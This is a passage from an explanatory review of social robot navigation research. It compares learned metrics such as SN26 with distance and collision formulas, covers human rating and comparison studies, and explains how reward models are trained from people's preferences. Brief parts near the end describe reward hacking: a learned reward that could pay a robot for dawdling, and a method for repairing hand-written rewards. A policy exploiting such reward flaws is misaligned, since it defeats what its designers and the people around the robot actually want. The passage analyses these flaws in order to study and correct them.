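Removing people who contradict themselves reduces noise, but removing those who disagree with the group can also exclude people with unusual but steady tastes, so the resulting metric represents typical raters better than unusual ones. Both thresholds are low, and the old metrics were compared with the same filtered ratings, so filtering alone can't explain why the learned metric did so much better.

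SN26, the learned metric, is a recurrent neural network. It reads a trajectory one step at a time, updates an internal memory at each step, and outputs a single score at the end. The inputs at each step fall into three groups:

- the robot's position, speed and acceleration relative to its goal, with some basic facts about the scene
- ordinary measurements, such as whether the robot has arrived or hit anything, the distance to the nearest person, the number of people within 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 m, and path efficiency
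- ten numbers that describe the task, such as its urgency, its risk, how far the robot should keep from people, and how far bumping into someone would be justified

The researchers used a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to generate the task numbers. They gave it each task description and asked where the task would rank from 0 to 100 on each quality compared with other tasks. SN26 learned from human ratings, but the context it uses depends on how Claude interpreted the descriptions.

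They trained the network on 90% of the trajectories and tested it on 211 unseen ones, keeping all versions of a trajectory in the same set. The table gives the correlation of several metrics with the ratings of the test trajectories. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for their ranks. A negative value means ratings fall as the metric rises.

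| Metric | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance to people | 0.009 | 0.397 |
| Cumulative heading change | 0.049 | 0.035 |
| Path efficiency | 0.105 | 0.050 |
| Share of time within 0.8 m of a person | -0.184 | -0.252 |
| Share of time within 0.4 m of a person | -0.316 | -0.422 |
| Success | 0.366 | 0.280 |
| Collisions with people | -0.385 | -0.374 |
| Most people within 0.4 m at once | -0.415 | -0.420 |
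| Learned metric (SN26) | 0.797 | 0.684 |

With 211 trajectories, a Pearson correlation weaker than about 0.14 could easily be chance, so path efficiency and heading change may have no relation to the ratings. The strongest single formula, the number of people close by, accounts for about 17% of the variation in ratings (the square of 0.415), compared with about 64% for the learned metric. The choice of threshold also matters, since time within 0.4 m correlates much more strongly with the ratings than time within 0.8 m.

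### Why the learned metric does better

SN26 takes success, collisions, distances, intrusions and path efficiency as inputs, including many of the measurements that correlate weakly with ratings on their own. Those measurements must therefore carry useful information, and much of the weakness comes from using them one at a time. For example, the collision count is zero for every trajectory without a collision, so it can't rank them. Path efficiency, like SPL, doesn't account for people. A model given both collision count and path efficiency can learn that efficiency matters little after a collision.

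Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues removed the network's inputs in groups to see which it needed, and measured the average error on the scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.160 for the full model, 0.190 without the collision inputs, 0.191 without the intrusion inputs and 0.190 without the success inputs. These inputs overlap with each other and with the robot's position, so the network could partly compensate for losing any one group, and the increases probably understate how much it relies on them.

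The evidence that context matters is weaker. Removing task urgency and preferred speed raised the error only to 0.162, removing the risk inputs raised it to 0.161, and removing task importance, comfort and predictability raised it to 0.165. The researchers attribute the small effect of urgency to inconsistencies in the language model's answers. They never removed all the context inputs together, so the total contribution of context remains unknown.

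They also tested the effect of context by using the finished metric to score identical movements under different task descriptions. In the simulated scenes, one or three people stood or walked between the robot and its goal. The robot took 101 paths that swung out by different amounts, at four speeds from 0.2 to 1.6 m/s. For a robot carrying laboratory samples of a deadly virus, the metric penalized the highest speed and close passes more heavily than for most other tasks. For a restaurant robot that had detected a fire and was looking for an extinguisher, the lowest speed scored close to zero on every path, and the metric penalized close passes less. For a robot keeping track of who was in the office, it penalized low speeds and wider paths less.

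These differences seem sensible, and no formula based only on positions could produce them. But the researchers judged these illustrative examples themselves, and nobody rated the trajectories. The examples therefore show that SN26 responds to context in a plausible direction, not that the differences are the right size.

The comparison in the table is also somewhat unfair to the formulas, because SN26 was trained on these raters' scores, while the formulas weren't fitted to any data. A better test would compare the network with a weighted sum of the same measurements, with weights fitted to the same ratings. The researchers don't report this comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement requires a neural network and how much comes from fitting to the ratings.

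The data was split by trajectory and not by rater, so the correlation of 0.797 is for new trajectories rated largely by the same people who rated the training data. On the control questions, which many people rated, SN26 differed from the mean rating by only 0.053 on average. This suggests that much of its 0.160 error on the test set comes from differences between individual raters, which no single score could match.

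The researchers hope that others will eventually train policies against such a metric, though they haven't done so themselves. The data deliberately include collisions and other bad driving, so a metric can correlate highly with human ratings largely because it separates bad trajectories from acceptable ones. Training depends more on the ranking of the best trajectories, and the study doesn't report a separate figure for that.

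### Why the two studies differ on distance

Distance to people was among the best metrics in *Metrics vs Surveys*, but its Pearson correlation in the SN26 data was nearly zero. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of statistic. Suppose five robots come within 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 8 m of someone and receive ratings of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6. Ratings mostly rise with distance, and Spearman's correlation is 0.70. Pearson's is only 0.27, because it measures how well a straight line fits and the robot at 8 m strongly affects that line. A straight line fits this relation poorly because people care a great deal whether a robot passes at 0.2 m or 0.8 m, but hardly at all whether it passes at 4 m or 8 m.

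Minimum distance had a rank correlation of 0.397 in the SN26 data. That would fall just short of strong on the scale used by Trepella and colleagues, who set the threshold at 0.4.

The two studies also measured different things under similar names. Trepella and colleagues averaged the distance to the nearest person at each moment over the run, whereas Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues took the smallest distance in the run. A robot that brushes past someone and then crosses an empty room may do well on the average but does badly on the minimum.

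Scaling adds to the difference. Within one scenario, the room and the number of people stay the same, so a larger gap usually means the robot made more effort to keep away. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues pooled trajectories from many rooms, where a large gap may only mean that nobody was nearby. Their ratings were also noisier, because most trajectories' ratings weren't averaged over 70 people to even out individual taste. Noise pulls correlations towards zero.

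### Ratings from people who met the robot

In both studies the raters watched from above. In *RESONATE*, which comes from the same Turin research group as *Metrics vs Surveys* and uses much the same scenarios, the raters walked around the robot. *RESONATE* tested eight controllers in eight scenarios with five repetitions each, for a total of 320 runs. Thirty participants took part in varying combinations and rated safety, friendliness, naturalness (how smoothly the robot moved) and avoidance foresight, without knowing which controller was in use.

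The researchers compare metrics with ratings in two scenarios, passing in a corridor and crossing paths with two people who start from the same side. In both, controllers that kept a larger average distance from the nearest person tended to receive higher safety ratings. The rank correlation across the eight controllers, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.8 in each scenario, which fits the result from the animations.

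For the other scenarios, the same calculation gives lower correlations of about 0.4 for overtaking, 0.2 for the room with standing and walking people, and -0.4 for two people crossing from opposite sides. In that last scenario, the controller with the largest average gap, 0.94 m, received the lowest safety rating, 1.9 out of 5, and the one with the smallest gap, 0.64 m, received the second highest, 3.7. With only eight controllers, a correlation needs to be above roughly 0.7 in magnitude to be clearly different from zero, so the negative value may be noise. Even so, the strong relation in the first two scenarios can't be taken as typical.

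The clearest case of a robot that kept its distance but displeased people came from the narrow turn scenario. A version of the dynamic window approach with an added cost for social work kept the largest average gap, 0.83 m, but it stopped halfway round the corner just as a pedestrian appeared and failed to reach the goal in four of its five runs. It was rated 1.0 for naturalness, the lowest possible score. A predictive planner with no social cost kept an average gap of 0.50 m and was rated 3.9. After correction for the number of tests, the only significant differences in the human ratings were in naturalness in this scenario.

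Heading change has a similar limitation because it measures how much a robot turns but not whether it stops. In the crossing with two people from the same side, ORCA turned through 13.4 radians on average and was rated 2.5 for naturalness. The cautious controller from the narrow turn turned through 3.4 radians but was rated 1.3 because it repeatedly stopped and started. People evidently disliked the stops more than the extra turning.

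The social work metric showed no consistent trend across controllers. But within each family of planners, the version built to reduce social work had the lowest social work and the highest or joint highest friendliness rating in the two scenarios the researchers examined. Social work may therefore be more useful for comparing versions of one planner than for ranking different planners, although two families in two scenarios are weak evidence for this.

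### How predictable a person's rating is

A metric can match human ratings only to the extent that the robot's movement determines those ratings. In *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023) tested how well other people and trained models can predict a person's rating from a record of the encounter.

Sixty participants followed a robot guide through a crowded warehouse in virtual reality. The robot usually headed efficiently for its destination, but occasionally it spun on the spot or went the wrong way for 20 seconds. The simulation paused before and after each change, and participants rated from 1 to 5 how competent the robot was, how surprising its behaviour was and how clear its intentions were. A single underlying factor explained 77% of the variation in the three ratings. Participants seem to have based all three largely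 on one overall impression.

The researchers then showed 100 other people eight-second records of 120 of these moments and paid a bonus for each correct guess of the follower's rating. When the observers saw a moving plot of the robot, the people and the obstacles, they guessed the exact competence rating 40% of the time and were off by about one point on average. When they saw only a rendering of the follower's face, they were right 19% of the time, about the same as random guessing. Adding the face to the plot raised their accuracy only to 42%.

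The best of the trained models, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), did better from the same positions and movements. It guessed exactly right 52% of the time, with an average error of 0.88 points. The model tended to do better when the robot mostly kept to one behaviour, while the human observers tended to do better when the behaviour changed or other people interfered. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) reports a newer model that predicts competence and intention more accurately than the best earlier supervised model.

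An average error of about one point on a five-point scale is a reason for caution about both studies that used top-down ratings, because they measured how well metrics match the opinions of onlookers, which are an imperfect guide to the opinion of the person in the encounter. The error also means that some of the poor agreement between metrics and ratings would remain whatever formula was used.

Zhang and colleagues' models did better when they only had to predict whether a rating was low. For people whose data they had not seen, the models averaged 0.62 on the F1 score, which combines how many of the relevant cases a model finds with how often the cases it picks are right. They had averaged 0.25 on the five-point scale, but part of the gain comes from guessing between two answers instead of five. The researchers also asked 45 passers-by at Yale University to follow a physical robot that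 showed the same three behaviours. A model trained on their ratings scored around 0.6 on the two-way question, with large differences from person to person.

These results suggest that a robot could learn to detect when it is doing badly, which is the use Zhang and colleagues intend. However, their robot's mistakes were obvious, and the person following it mainly wanted to be led to the right place. It is much easier to tell spinning on the spot from normal driving than to tell a considerate pass from a merely safe one.

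## Experiments on how people compare navigation behaviours

In a pairwise comparison, researchers show people two trajectories and ask which is better. The answers can train a reward model, a network that predicts which behaviour people prefer and whose output then serves as a reward. Researchers first have to decide whether to use comparisons or ratings, whether to show whole trajectories or short segments, whether to allow ties, and whether to set both trajectories in the same scene.

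### Ratings and comparisons

A rating places a trajectory on an absolute scale, while a comparison gives only its relative quality, according to *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), which tested both methods on videos of computer-generated gestures. Someone who prefers robot B to robot A may still find both rude. However, raters need a consistent idea of what each point on the scale means, so the paper recommends labelling every point and showing people poor and excellent examples before they start.

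With labels and instructions, people can rate navigation fairly consistently. In *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation*, Bachiller, Rodriguez-Criado and colleagues (2021) asked six people to score 13,406 simulated clips from 0 ("unacceptable") to 100 ("perfect"). They repeated 200 clips for each rater and measured consistency for four of the six using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. When the question was whether the robot disturbed anyone, kappa was 0.81 to 0.88 between a rater's earlier and repeated scores, and 0.56 to 0.85 between pairs of raters. When the question also covered how efficiently the robot moved towards its goal, raters' agreement with their own earlier scores dropped to 0.71–0.76. Some of the consistency probably came from the instructions, which told raters that a robot can be more disturbing the closer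 it gets.

People can compare trajectories without a rating scale, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly. With $n$ trajectories there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 4 trajectories make 6 pairs and 30 make 435. This growth matters most to researchers who want a complete ranking, since a reward model can learn from a sample of the pairs.

Keselman, Shih and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Algorithms From Pairwise User Preferences*, collected both ratings and rankings of the same four robots. The robots used the same planner with different settings, in simulations built from recordings of real crowds. The 113 people in the analysis first watched each robot alone and rated how competent it seemed and how wary they were of it. They then watched all four together and ranked them, without ties, by how they thought robots should move. The table shows results for SortCMA, the settings the researchers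 tuned with pairwise comparisons. Among the other settings, "metric" was tuned to a formula, and "default" was based on a study of how pedestrians walk.

| Scene | Ratings | Forced ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | SortCMA clearly best | 55% preferred metric to SortCMA, a statistical tie |
| Zara | All similar | 68% preferred SortCMA to metric |
| Univ | SortCMA slightly best | 73% preferred metric to SortCMA |
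| ETH | SortCMA and metric best | 81% preferred default to SortCMA |

Rating and ranking produced different winners, but the videos also differed. The rating videos marked every collision with a pedestrian, while the ranking videos omitted these marks to make four robots easier to watch. Viewers who don't notice a collision won't penalise the robot for it, which may explain the reversals in Univ and ETH. For Zara, Keselman and colleagues suggest that ranking revealed small differences that the ratings missed, but the missing marks could also have contributed.

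### How much one answer is worth

A comparison carries at most one bit of information, as Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, point out. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely beforehand. If one answer has probability $p$, the information is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

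When 95% of people would choose the same robot from a pair, each answer carries at most 0.29 bits of information. A five-point rating can carry up to 2.3 bits, and a ranking of four robots up to 4.6.

Inconsistent answers carry less. *FARPLS* (2024) gives an idea of how much less, from a study in which people compared videos of a robot arm moving cans. The labelling system repeated ten pairs for each participant. With ordinary side-by-side videos, people gave the same answer to a repeated pair 79% of the time. If each answer has an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of being a slip, two answers to the same pair match with probability

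$$1 - 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

A match rate of 79% implies a slip rate of about 12%, so a yes-or-no answer to a comparison carries at most $1 - H(0.12)$, or about 0.47 bits. This estimate is rough because it treats all pairs as equally hard and ignores the neutral answer that *FARPLS* also allowed.

A second group in the same study had extra help, including buttons that jumped to key moments and charts of how unusual each trajectory was. They gave the same answer 89% of the time, but took 39% longer over the whole task. The help may also have steered them towards the features the designers chose to display, which would raise consistency without bringing the answers closer to what people care about. The two groups' confidence in their answers didn't differ significantly, so confidence is a poor guide to consistency.

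A comparison also doesn't record why someone made a choice. One person may reject a robot because it braked hard and another because it passed too close, but both give the same answer. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), a benchmark for robot policies in simulation, requires people to write down their reasons, and reports that this made their answers more accurate. Hirota and colleagues replace the comparison with a remark about a single trajectory, such as "move farther from the stove". In their user studies with a robot arm, subjective scores were on average 23.9% higher when the robot learned from such remarks than when it learned from comparisons. But the robot first had to be trained on a dataset that linked phrases to differences between trajectories.

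### Ties

People struggle to choose consistently between two nearly equal trajectories, and they answer randomly if they can't report a tie. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) tested comparisons with an "About Equal" option against a slider on which people mark how strongly they prefer one trajectory. People found the comparisons slightly but consistently easier. The slider performed significantly better on quantitative measures overall, although in one experiment the two methods didn't differ significantly in the rewards they achieved.

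Keselman and colleagues handled near-ties differently while tuning SortCMA. When two trajectories looked the same, the person tuning the robot could leave the choice to a formula made of ordinary metrics. In the later rounds, this happened nearly half the time. This saved effort, but many of the preferences used to tune the robot came from the formula rather than the person.

### Whole trajectories, segments and scenes

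A common way to produce pairs is to run one policy through many random scenes and cut its trajectories into segments a few seconds long. Each answer then applies to a short stretch of behaviour, but viewers do not see how the encounter began or ended. As a compromise, Bachiller and colleagues showed four-second clips and asked viewers to score only the last second. The rest of the trajectory may affect ratings. Keselman and colleagues found that people who regularly skipped the ends of videos gave significantly different ratings from those who watched nearly everything, though the skippers may have been paying less attention.

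Another problem is that when two segments come from different scenes, the viewer is partly comparing the scenes. A robot that stays 3 m from a pedestrian may have made room for them, or its route may never have gone near them, while the other segment may come from a crowded corner. Using the same scene for both trajectories removes this problem, but a typical trained policy is deterministic, so the two trajectories would be identical.

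De Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz (2024), in *EnQuery*, get around this by training four policies to take different routes. All four start as copies of a policy that can already reach the goal, and all keep the same reward. The researchers add a term to the quantity that training minimises for each policy $i$:

$$L_i = -\tilde{\kappa}\,\alpha(d_g)\sum_{j \neq i} \lVert a_i - a_j \rVert^2 \qquad\quad \alpha(d_g) = \frac{d_g}{8} + \frac{1}{4}$$

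Here $a_i$ is the policy's command for forward and turning speed, $d_g$ is the distance to the goal in metres, and $\tilde{\kappa}$ sets the strength of the term. $L_i$ decreases as a policy's commands get further from those of the other three. The weight $\alpha$ is 1 when the robot is 6 m from the goal and 0.3 at 0.4 m, where the robot counts as having arrived. The routes can therefore spread out on the way and come together at the end.

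Navigation gets worse if the term is too strong. At the strength the researchers chose, the four policies reached the goal in 91% of runs, compared with 94% for the original policy. Some policies also made the robot drive in loops, so the researchers added a penalty for crossing its own path. They discarded trajectories with loops or collisions before making pairs.

One experiment compared pairs of whole trajectories from the same scene with pairs of four-second segments from random scenes. The choices came from a simulated respondent, not from people, and it always picked the trajectory with the larger minimum distance to the one person in the scene. A reward model was trained on each kind of pair and tested on the same kind. The same-scene model predicted the respondent's choices more accurately with fewer than 18 answers, and the segment model did so with 18 or more. The segment model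 did poorly on whole trajectories, while the same-scene model also worked well on segments.

The researchers then used the reward models to tune the original policy. The table gives averages over ten tuning runs for each tuned version.

| Pairs | Answers | Minimum distance to person | Success | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0 | 1.2 m | 94.0% | 0% |
| Same-scene trajectories | 15 | 3.2 m | 89.8% | 6.8% |
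| Same-scene trajectories | 60 | 2.1 m | 92.4% | 3.7% |
| Segments | 15 | 2.5 m | 93.9% | 2.4% |
| Segments | 60 | 2.7 m | 86.8% | 9.6% |

Fifteen same-scene answers produced the largest distance and 60 produced a smaller one, which is odd if more answers make a better reward model. This is possibly because the researchers selected the version with the highest success rate from each tuning run, regardless of the distance it kept.

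The simulated respondent always followed a simple distance rule, so the test measures how few answers the method needs to recover such a rule. De Heuvel and colleagues also expected same-scene pairs to make people's answers more reliable, but they left testing this to a later user study.

### The same pairs in three interfaces

In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of trajectories made with EnQuery. Each participant judged their own 25 pairs three times, in virtual reality, in top-down video and in first-person video, and the 31 participants gave 2,325 answers in total. In virtual reality, participants stood where the simulated person stood and could look around. The first-person video showed the robot from the same position, with a camera that followed it. The top-down video showed the whole path, with a wooden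 mannequin in the person's place. The order of the interfaces varied at random. Participants saw the two trajectories one after the other, couldn't replay them and had to choose one.

Participants felt more confident in their judgements in virtual reality than with either kind of video, and most ranked it the most useful. But their choices often changed between interfaces.

| Interfaces | Average agreement | Standard deviation across participants |
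|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality and top-down video | 69.2% | 9.6 points |
| Virtual reality and first-person video | 68.6% | 11.8 points |
| Top-down and first-person video | 67.0% | 14.2 points |

Random choices would agree 50% of the time. De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that people's preferences change with the interface. However, each pair appeared only once in each interface, so the experiment cannot separate the interface's effect from participants' ordinary inconsistency.

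The estimated effect of the interface depends on how consistently participants answered. If they made no mistakes, their preferences changed on about 32% of pairs. If they were as consistent as the people in *FARPLS* with ordinary videos, two answers would agree 79% of the time without any change of preference, so the observed 68% agreement would mean that preferences changed on just under a fifth of pairs. If they would have agreed with themselves only 68% of the time in a single interface, the interface had no measurable effect. This is possible because all the pairs shared a start and a goal, so many choices may have been close, and participants couldn't answer "equal".

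The table doesn't help to separate these cases. All three agreement figures are almost the same, whereas virtual reality and first-person video should agree most if viewpoint were what mattered. De Heuvel and colleagues also note considerable variation between participants. With only 25 pairs per participant, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points. This accounts for nearly all the variation in agreement between virtual reality and top-down video, but not for the 14.2 points between the two kinds of video.

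The direction of the changes is better evidence for an interface effect. When participants' choices differed, they tended to choose shorter and straighter paths in the videos than in virtual reality, and the robot sometimes passed closer to the person. Random slips should not favour one kind of path. But the researchers compared six measures across three combinations of interfaces, so a few could lean one way by chance. They ran no significance tests on these differences because they hadn't controlled how the two trajectories in a pair differed. The simulated person also stood still, so the results don't cover encounters in which a robot and a pedestrian have to make room for each other.

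In *Virtual reality check*, a museum experiment by the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, people met a service robot in a real exhibition, in a virtual copy or in a game-like version on a screen. The setting had no significant effect on their trust or engagement. People could trust a robot equally in all three settings and still prefer different paths, so this result doesn't contradict the interface experiment. De Heuvel and colleagues' advice to use one interface while collecting data is sensible either way, since it prevents any interface effect from adding noise to the data.

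### What people object to when they meet the robot

Zhou, Vroon and Kortuem (2024), in *Exploring Human Preferences for Adapting Inappropriate Robot Navigation Behaviors*, asked people why they found a robot's behaviour inappropriate, since comparisons don't record people's reasons. Twelve people with design experience each walked through a laboratory crossing six times while a small wheeled robot moved around them. The main path was 1.2 m wide. An operator steered the robot by remote control through at least 21 planned actions, such as blocking the way or accelerating. Participants pressed a button whenever the robot behaved inappropriately, then watched the recordings and explained each press.

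Participants reported 139 inappropriate moments. The robot was blocking the way in 59 of them and accelerating in 48, but participants complained that it came too close in only 5. When they explained why a moment bothered them, they mentioned safety 79 times, interference with their walking 38 times and confusion about the robot 33 times. They also described disrespect and mental effort, which navigation research has rarely studied. Most complaints about speed were that the robot was too slow or standing still.

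Five complaints about closeness is surprisingly few given how many metrics are based on distance, but distance may matter more than this count suggests. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people accept closer passes in a narrow space because they have no choice. The counts also depend on the script, since a robot scripted to block people will draw complaints about blocking. A person who felt unsafe as the robot accelerated towards them may have been reacting to the shrinking gap as well as the speed.

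A week later, the same participants imagined twelve possible responses to each moment and rated how appropriate each would be. On average, they rated moving to one side and stopping highest, at 1.19 on a scale that appears to run from -2 to 2, and carrying on lowest, at -1.43. The highest-rated response overall was not the best for every kind of complaint, and the researchers doubt that it would suit open spaces.

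Zhou and colleagues also argue that people want the robot to adapt rather than adapt themselves, because every change participants suggested was to the robot's behaviour. They report a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-42}$ for this result if people were equally likely to suggest changing the robot's behaviour or their own. But the calculation treats the 139 moments as independent, although they came from 12 people. The interview's focus on how the robot should adapt may also have encouraged such answers.

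### Whose preference the answers record

Zhou and colleagues' participants were pedestrians, and none of them was waiting for a delivery from the robot. A robot that moves aside and stops whenever someone approaches would suit them, but the person expecting the delivery and the operator paying for the robot's time might prefer one that kept moving.

An interface can also change the role a person takes. In virtual reality, participants stood where the robot would pass them. In the top-down video, they watched it pass a mannequin, which is closer to how an operator sees a robot on a screen. This could explain why they accepted straighter paths in that video. However, viewers of the first-person video also favoured shorter, straighter paths than in virtual reality, even though it kept the pedestrian's viewpoint. Even if top-down viewers judge consistently, their answers may not match those of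 the person in the encounter. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, onlookers were off by about one point out of five from that person's ratings.

Recruitment narrows the range of opinions further. Participants in the interface experiment had a mean age of 24.6 and rated their experience of robotics at 3.6 out of 7 on average. Their answers are weak evidence of how an older person with a walking frame would want a robot to pass.

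For SortCMA's tuning, the researchers set a goal for each scene, such as using the inner lane without hitting people. Whoever made the comparisons chose the trajectory closer to that goal. Keselman and colleagues acknowledge that these preferences didn't match those of the people they surveyed, although the missing collision marks may explain part of the mismatch.

Pedestrians also disagree with each other. In Zhou and colleagues' study, one participant complained only about acceleration, while for two others more than 65% of complaints were about blocking and fewer than 15% about acceleration. Participants made between 2 and 18 complaints each. A reward model trained on their pooled answers would learn a compromise weighted towards those who answered most often.

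## Training a policy on people's comparisons

Researchers can't train a policy on comparisons directly with ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for each step. They first turn the answers into such a reward. The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has five steps:

1. A policy drives a robot, usually in simulation, and the researchers store its trajectories.
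2. People look at pairs of trajectories or segments and choose the better one in each pair.
3. The researchers fit a reward model to those choices.
4. They train the policy to earn as much reward from the model as it can.
5. The changed policy produces new trajectories, people compare those, and the cycle starts again.

Repeating the steps matters because a reward model is most reliable for behaviour similar to what people have compared. Training moves the policy towards whatever the model scores highly, which may be behaviour that nobody has judged. New comparisons of that behaviour can expose the model's errors. Some researchers still do the steps only once because people's time is expensive.

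### From choices to a reward

The reward model is a network that takes in the robot's situation and movement at one step and outputs a number. Adding up these numbers over a segment gives the segment's summed reward. If two segments have summed rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, the standard Bradley-Terry model predicts that a person will prefer segment 1 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

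With summed rewards of 2 and 1, the predicted probability is 73%. Equal sums give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Wang and colleagues print the denominator as a single exponential of the two sums added together. This is presumably a misprint, since sums of 2 and 1 would then give probabilities of 37% and 14%, which don't add up to 100%.

The researchers fit the network by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly its predictions match people's answers:

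$$L = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big[\, y \ln P(1 \succ 2) + (1-y) \ln P(2 \succ 1) \,\big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the person chose segment 1, 0 if they chose segment 2 and 0.5 if they called it a tie. When the model predicts 73% for segment 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person agrees and 1.31 if they choose segment 2. Training on each choice moves the two sums apart or together, and the size of the gradient with respect to their difference is the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. The gradient is 0.27 if the person agrees and 0.73 if they disagree, so a surprising answer changes the model more. Unfortunately, this means that a person's mistake on an easy pair also has a large effect.

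People judge whole segments, but the network has to assign a reward to each step. When two faults occur together, such as hard braking and a close pass, the network can learn how much each one affected people's judgments only from other pairs in which the robot did one and not the other.

Comparisons of equally long segments also don't determine the overall level of the reward. If the model's output rises by 0.1 at every step, both segments in a 35-step pair gain 3.5, and every prediction stays the same. But the change affects training because longer runs gain more. Robot A from the earlier worked example, which arrives in 40 steps, gains 4.0, while robot B, which takes 52, gains 5.2. A robot that never arrives gains 0.1 per step until time runs out. A reward model can therefore predict every answer correctly and still reward a robot for taking longer.

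### A reward learned entirely from comparisons

Wang and colleagues describe their method, FAPL (feedback-efficient active preference learning), as the first to use active preference learning for social navigation. "Active" means the method selects which pairs to show raters. FAPL uses no metric reward, so it has to learn even that collisions are bad from people's choices. The raters therefore need to see bad navigation as well as good.

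An untrained policy is a poor source of trajectories because it moves almost at random and reaches few kinds of situation. Raters can't easily judge which of two aimless movements is more considerate. Wang and colleagues instead started with 500 demonstrations in which they drove the simulated robot to its goal with a keyboard. These gave raters something good to compare other behaviour with. FAPL stores the demonstrations without a reward, and raters can prefer another trajectory, so it doesn't automatically treat a demonstration as good.

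The researchers also trained a policy to seek out unfamiliar situations. Its reward in situation $s$ was

$$r(s) = \ln\big(1 + \bar{d}_k(s)\big)$$

where $\bar{d}_k(s)$ is the average distance between $s$ and the $k$ most similar situations in its experience. "Distance" here means how different the recorded positions, speeds and directions are. A situation identical to its $k$ nearest neighbours earns 0, an average distance of 1 earns 0.69 and an average distance of 3 earns 1.39. Maximising this reward spreads the robot's experience widely, which is what a high state entropy means. The reward has no term for courtesy or collisions, so the policy has no reason to avoid people. That is useful at this stage, since Wang and colleagues warn that learning from demonstrations without collisions can produce a policy that values comfort but not safety.

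This exploration lasted 3,000 runs. The researchers set aside the first 1,000 because the robot still moved incoherently, and took the initial comparisons from the demonstrations and the later runs.

Ten raters, all students or professionals in robotics, then made 1,500 comparisons. Each segment lasted 35 steps, or about 15 seconds, and raters could report a tie. Watching 1,500 pairs at normal speed, one segment at a time, would take 12.5 hours. The researchers collected another 1,500 comparisons for APL, a version without the demonstrations and exploration, to test whether these made people's answers more useful.

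FAPL has people compare the pairs of segments about which the current reward model is most uncertain. For these pairs, the predicted probability that a person prefers one segment to the other is close to 50%, so an answer can be most informative. But the model may be uncertain because the two segments are equally good, and then the answer may be little more than a guess.

FAPL's training algorithm, soft actor-critic, learns from stored steps, including some from much earlier versions of the policy. Each step is stored with a reward that goes out of date when the reward model changes, so the last part of FAPL recalculates all stored rewards after every update of the model. Otherwise, the policy would learn partly from judgements that later answers had corrected. The researchers trained the policy for 10,000 runs in this way.

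Learning the reward removes the need to choose weights by hand, but someone still has to choose the reward model's inputs. Wang and colleagues left out pedestrians' speeds because a physical robot can't easily measure them precisely. The model receives only people's positions and the directions they face at a given step, so it can't distinguish a close pass by someone strolling from the same pass by someone running, even if every rater cared about the difference.

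Wang and colleagues' reward model reflects what ten onlookers from robotics thought would be comfortable for simulated pedestrians, although they describe it as embedding human comfort.

### Keeping the metric reward

Many systems keep a metric reward for the task and add a learned reward to it. A program can reliably detect arrival and collisions, so using people's comparisons to teach a network to recognise them would be wasteful. Marta (2025) similarly notes in *Towards safe, aligned, and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback* that most robot tasks come with predefined goals, such as reaching a waypoint.

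In the experiment with three interfaces, de Heuvel and colleagues trained one reward model on the answers from each interface and used the mixture

$$r = 0.2\, r_{\text{learned}} + 0.8\, r_{\text{task}}$$

The task reward had terms for arrival, time taken, collisions, running out of time, jerk and the robot crossing its own path. The participants' answers couldn't have replaced it, because they gave a reward model no evidence about collisions and very little about whether the robot reached the right place. The pairs contained no collisions, and the displays didn't mark the robot's start or goal.

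The influence of each reward depends on its range as well as its weight, which is 0.2 for the learned reward and 0.8 for the task reward. The learned reward lies between -1 and 1 at each step, and a run takes about 50 steps, so it can add or subtract at most about $0.2 \times 1 \times 50 = 10$ over a run. The largest task reward, presumably for arrival, is 20 and contributes $0.8 \times 20 = 16$. Arrival therefore counts for more than the difference between a run the reward model scores as perfect and one it scores as neutral. It counts for less than the difference between the best and worst possible scores, which is about 20.

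De Heuvel and colleagues chose the weight of 0.2 by trial to keep training stable, so it isn't a measure of how much people care about the way the robot moves compared with whether it reaches its goal. In 1,000 simulated tests, the three tuned policies reached their goals in 94.1% to 94.9% of runs, against 94.8% for the baseline policy, so tuning had little effect on success. The average minimum distance to the person also changed little, from 1.25 m for the baseline to between 1.20 and 1.33 m for the tuned policies.

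Another way to keep a metric reward is to learn only a correction to it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use

$$r_{\text{repaired}} = r_{\text{hand-written}} + g$$

where a network learns the correction $g$ from comparisons. Suppose the formula ranks robot A above robot B, but a person prefers B. The correction could raise B's reward or lower A's, and the answer doesn't settle which is right. The method favours lowering A's, on the theory that hand-written rewards usually go wrong by rewarding behaviour they shouldn't. When the formula already ranks a pair as the person does, the method keeps the correction close to zero.

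This method could suit social navigation, where a metric reward may score most trajectories correctly but misjudge a few that the policy learns to produce during training. The method looks for these errors by comparing trajectories from the policy trained on the current reward with trajectories from a separate reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested it on four simulated problems: traffic control, insulin dosing, pandemic restrictions and a small grid puzzle. It matched or beat every rival method and often needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, a program generated the preferences from a known true reward, and none of the problems involved a robot among pedestrians.

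### Choosing the balance after training

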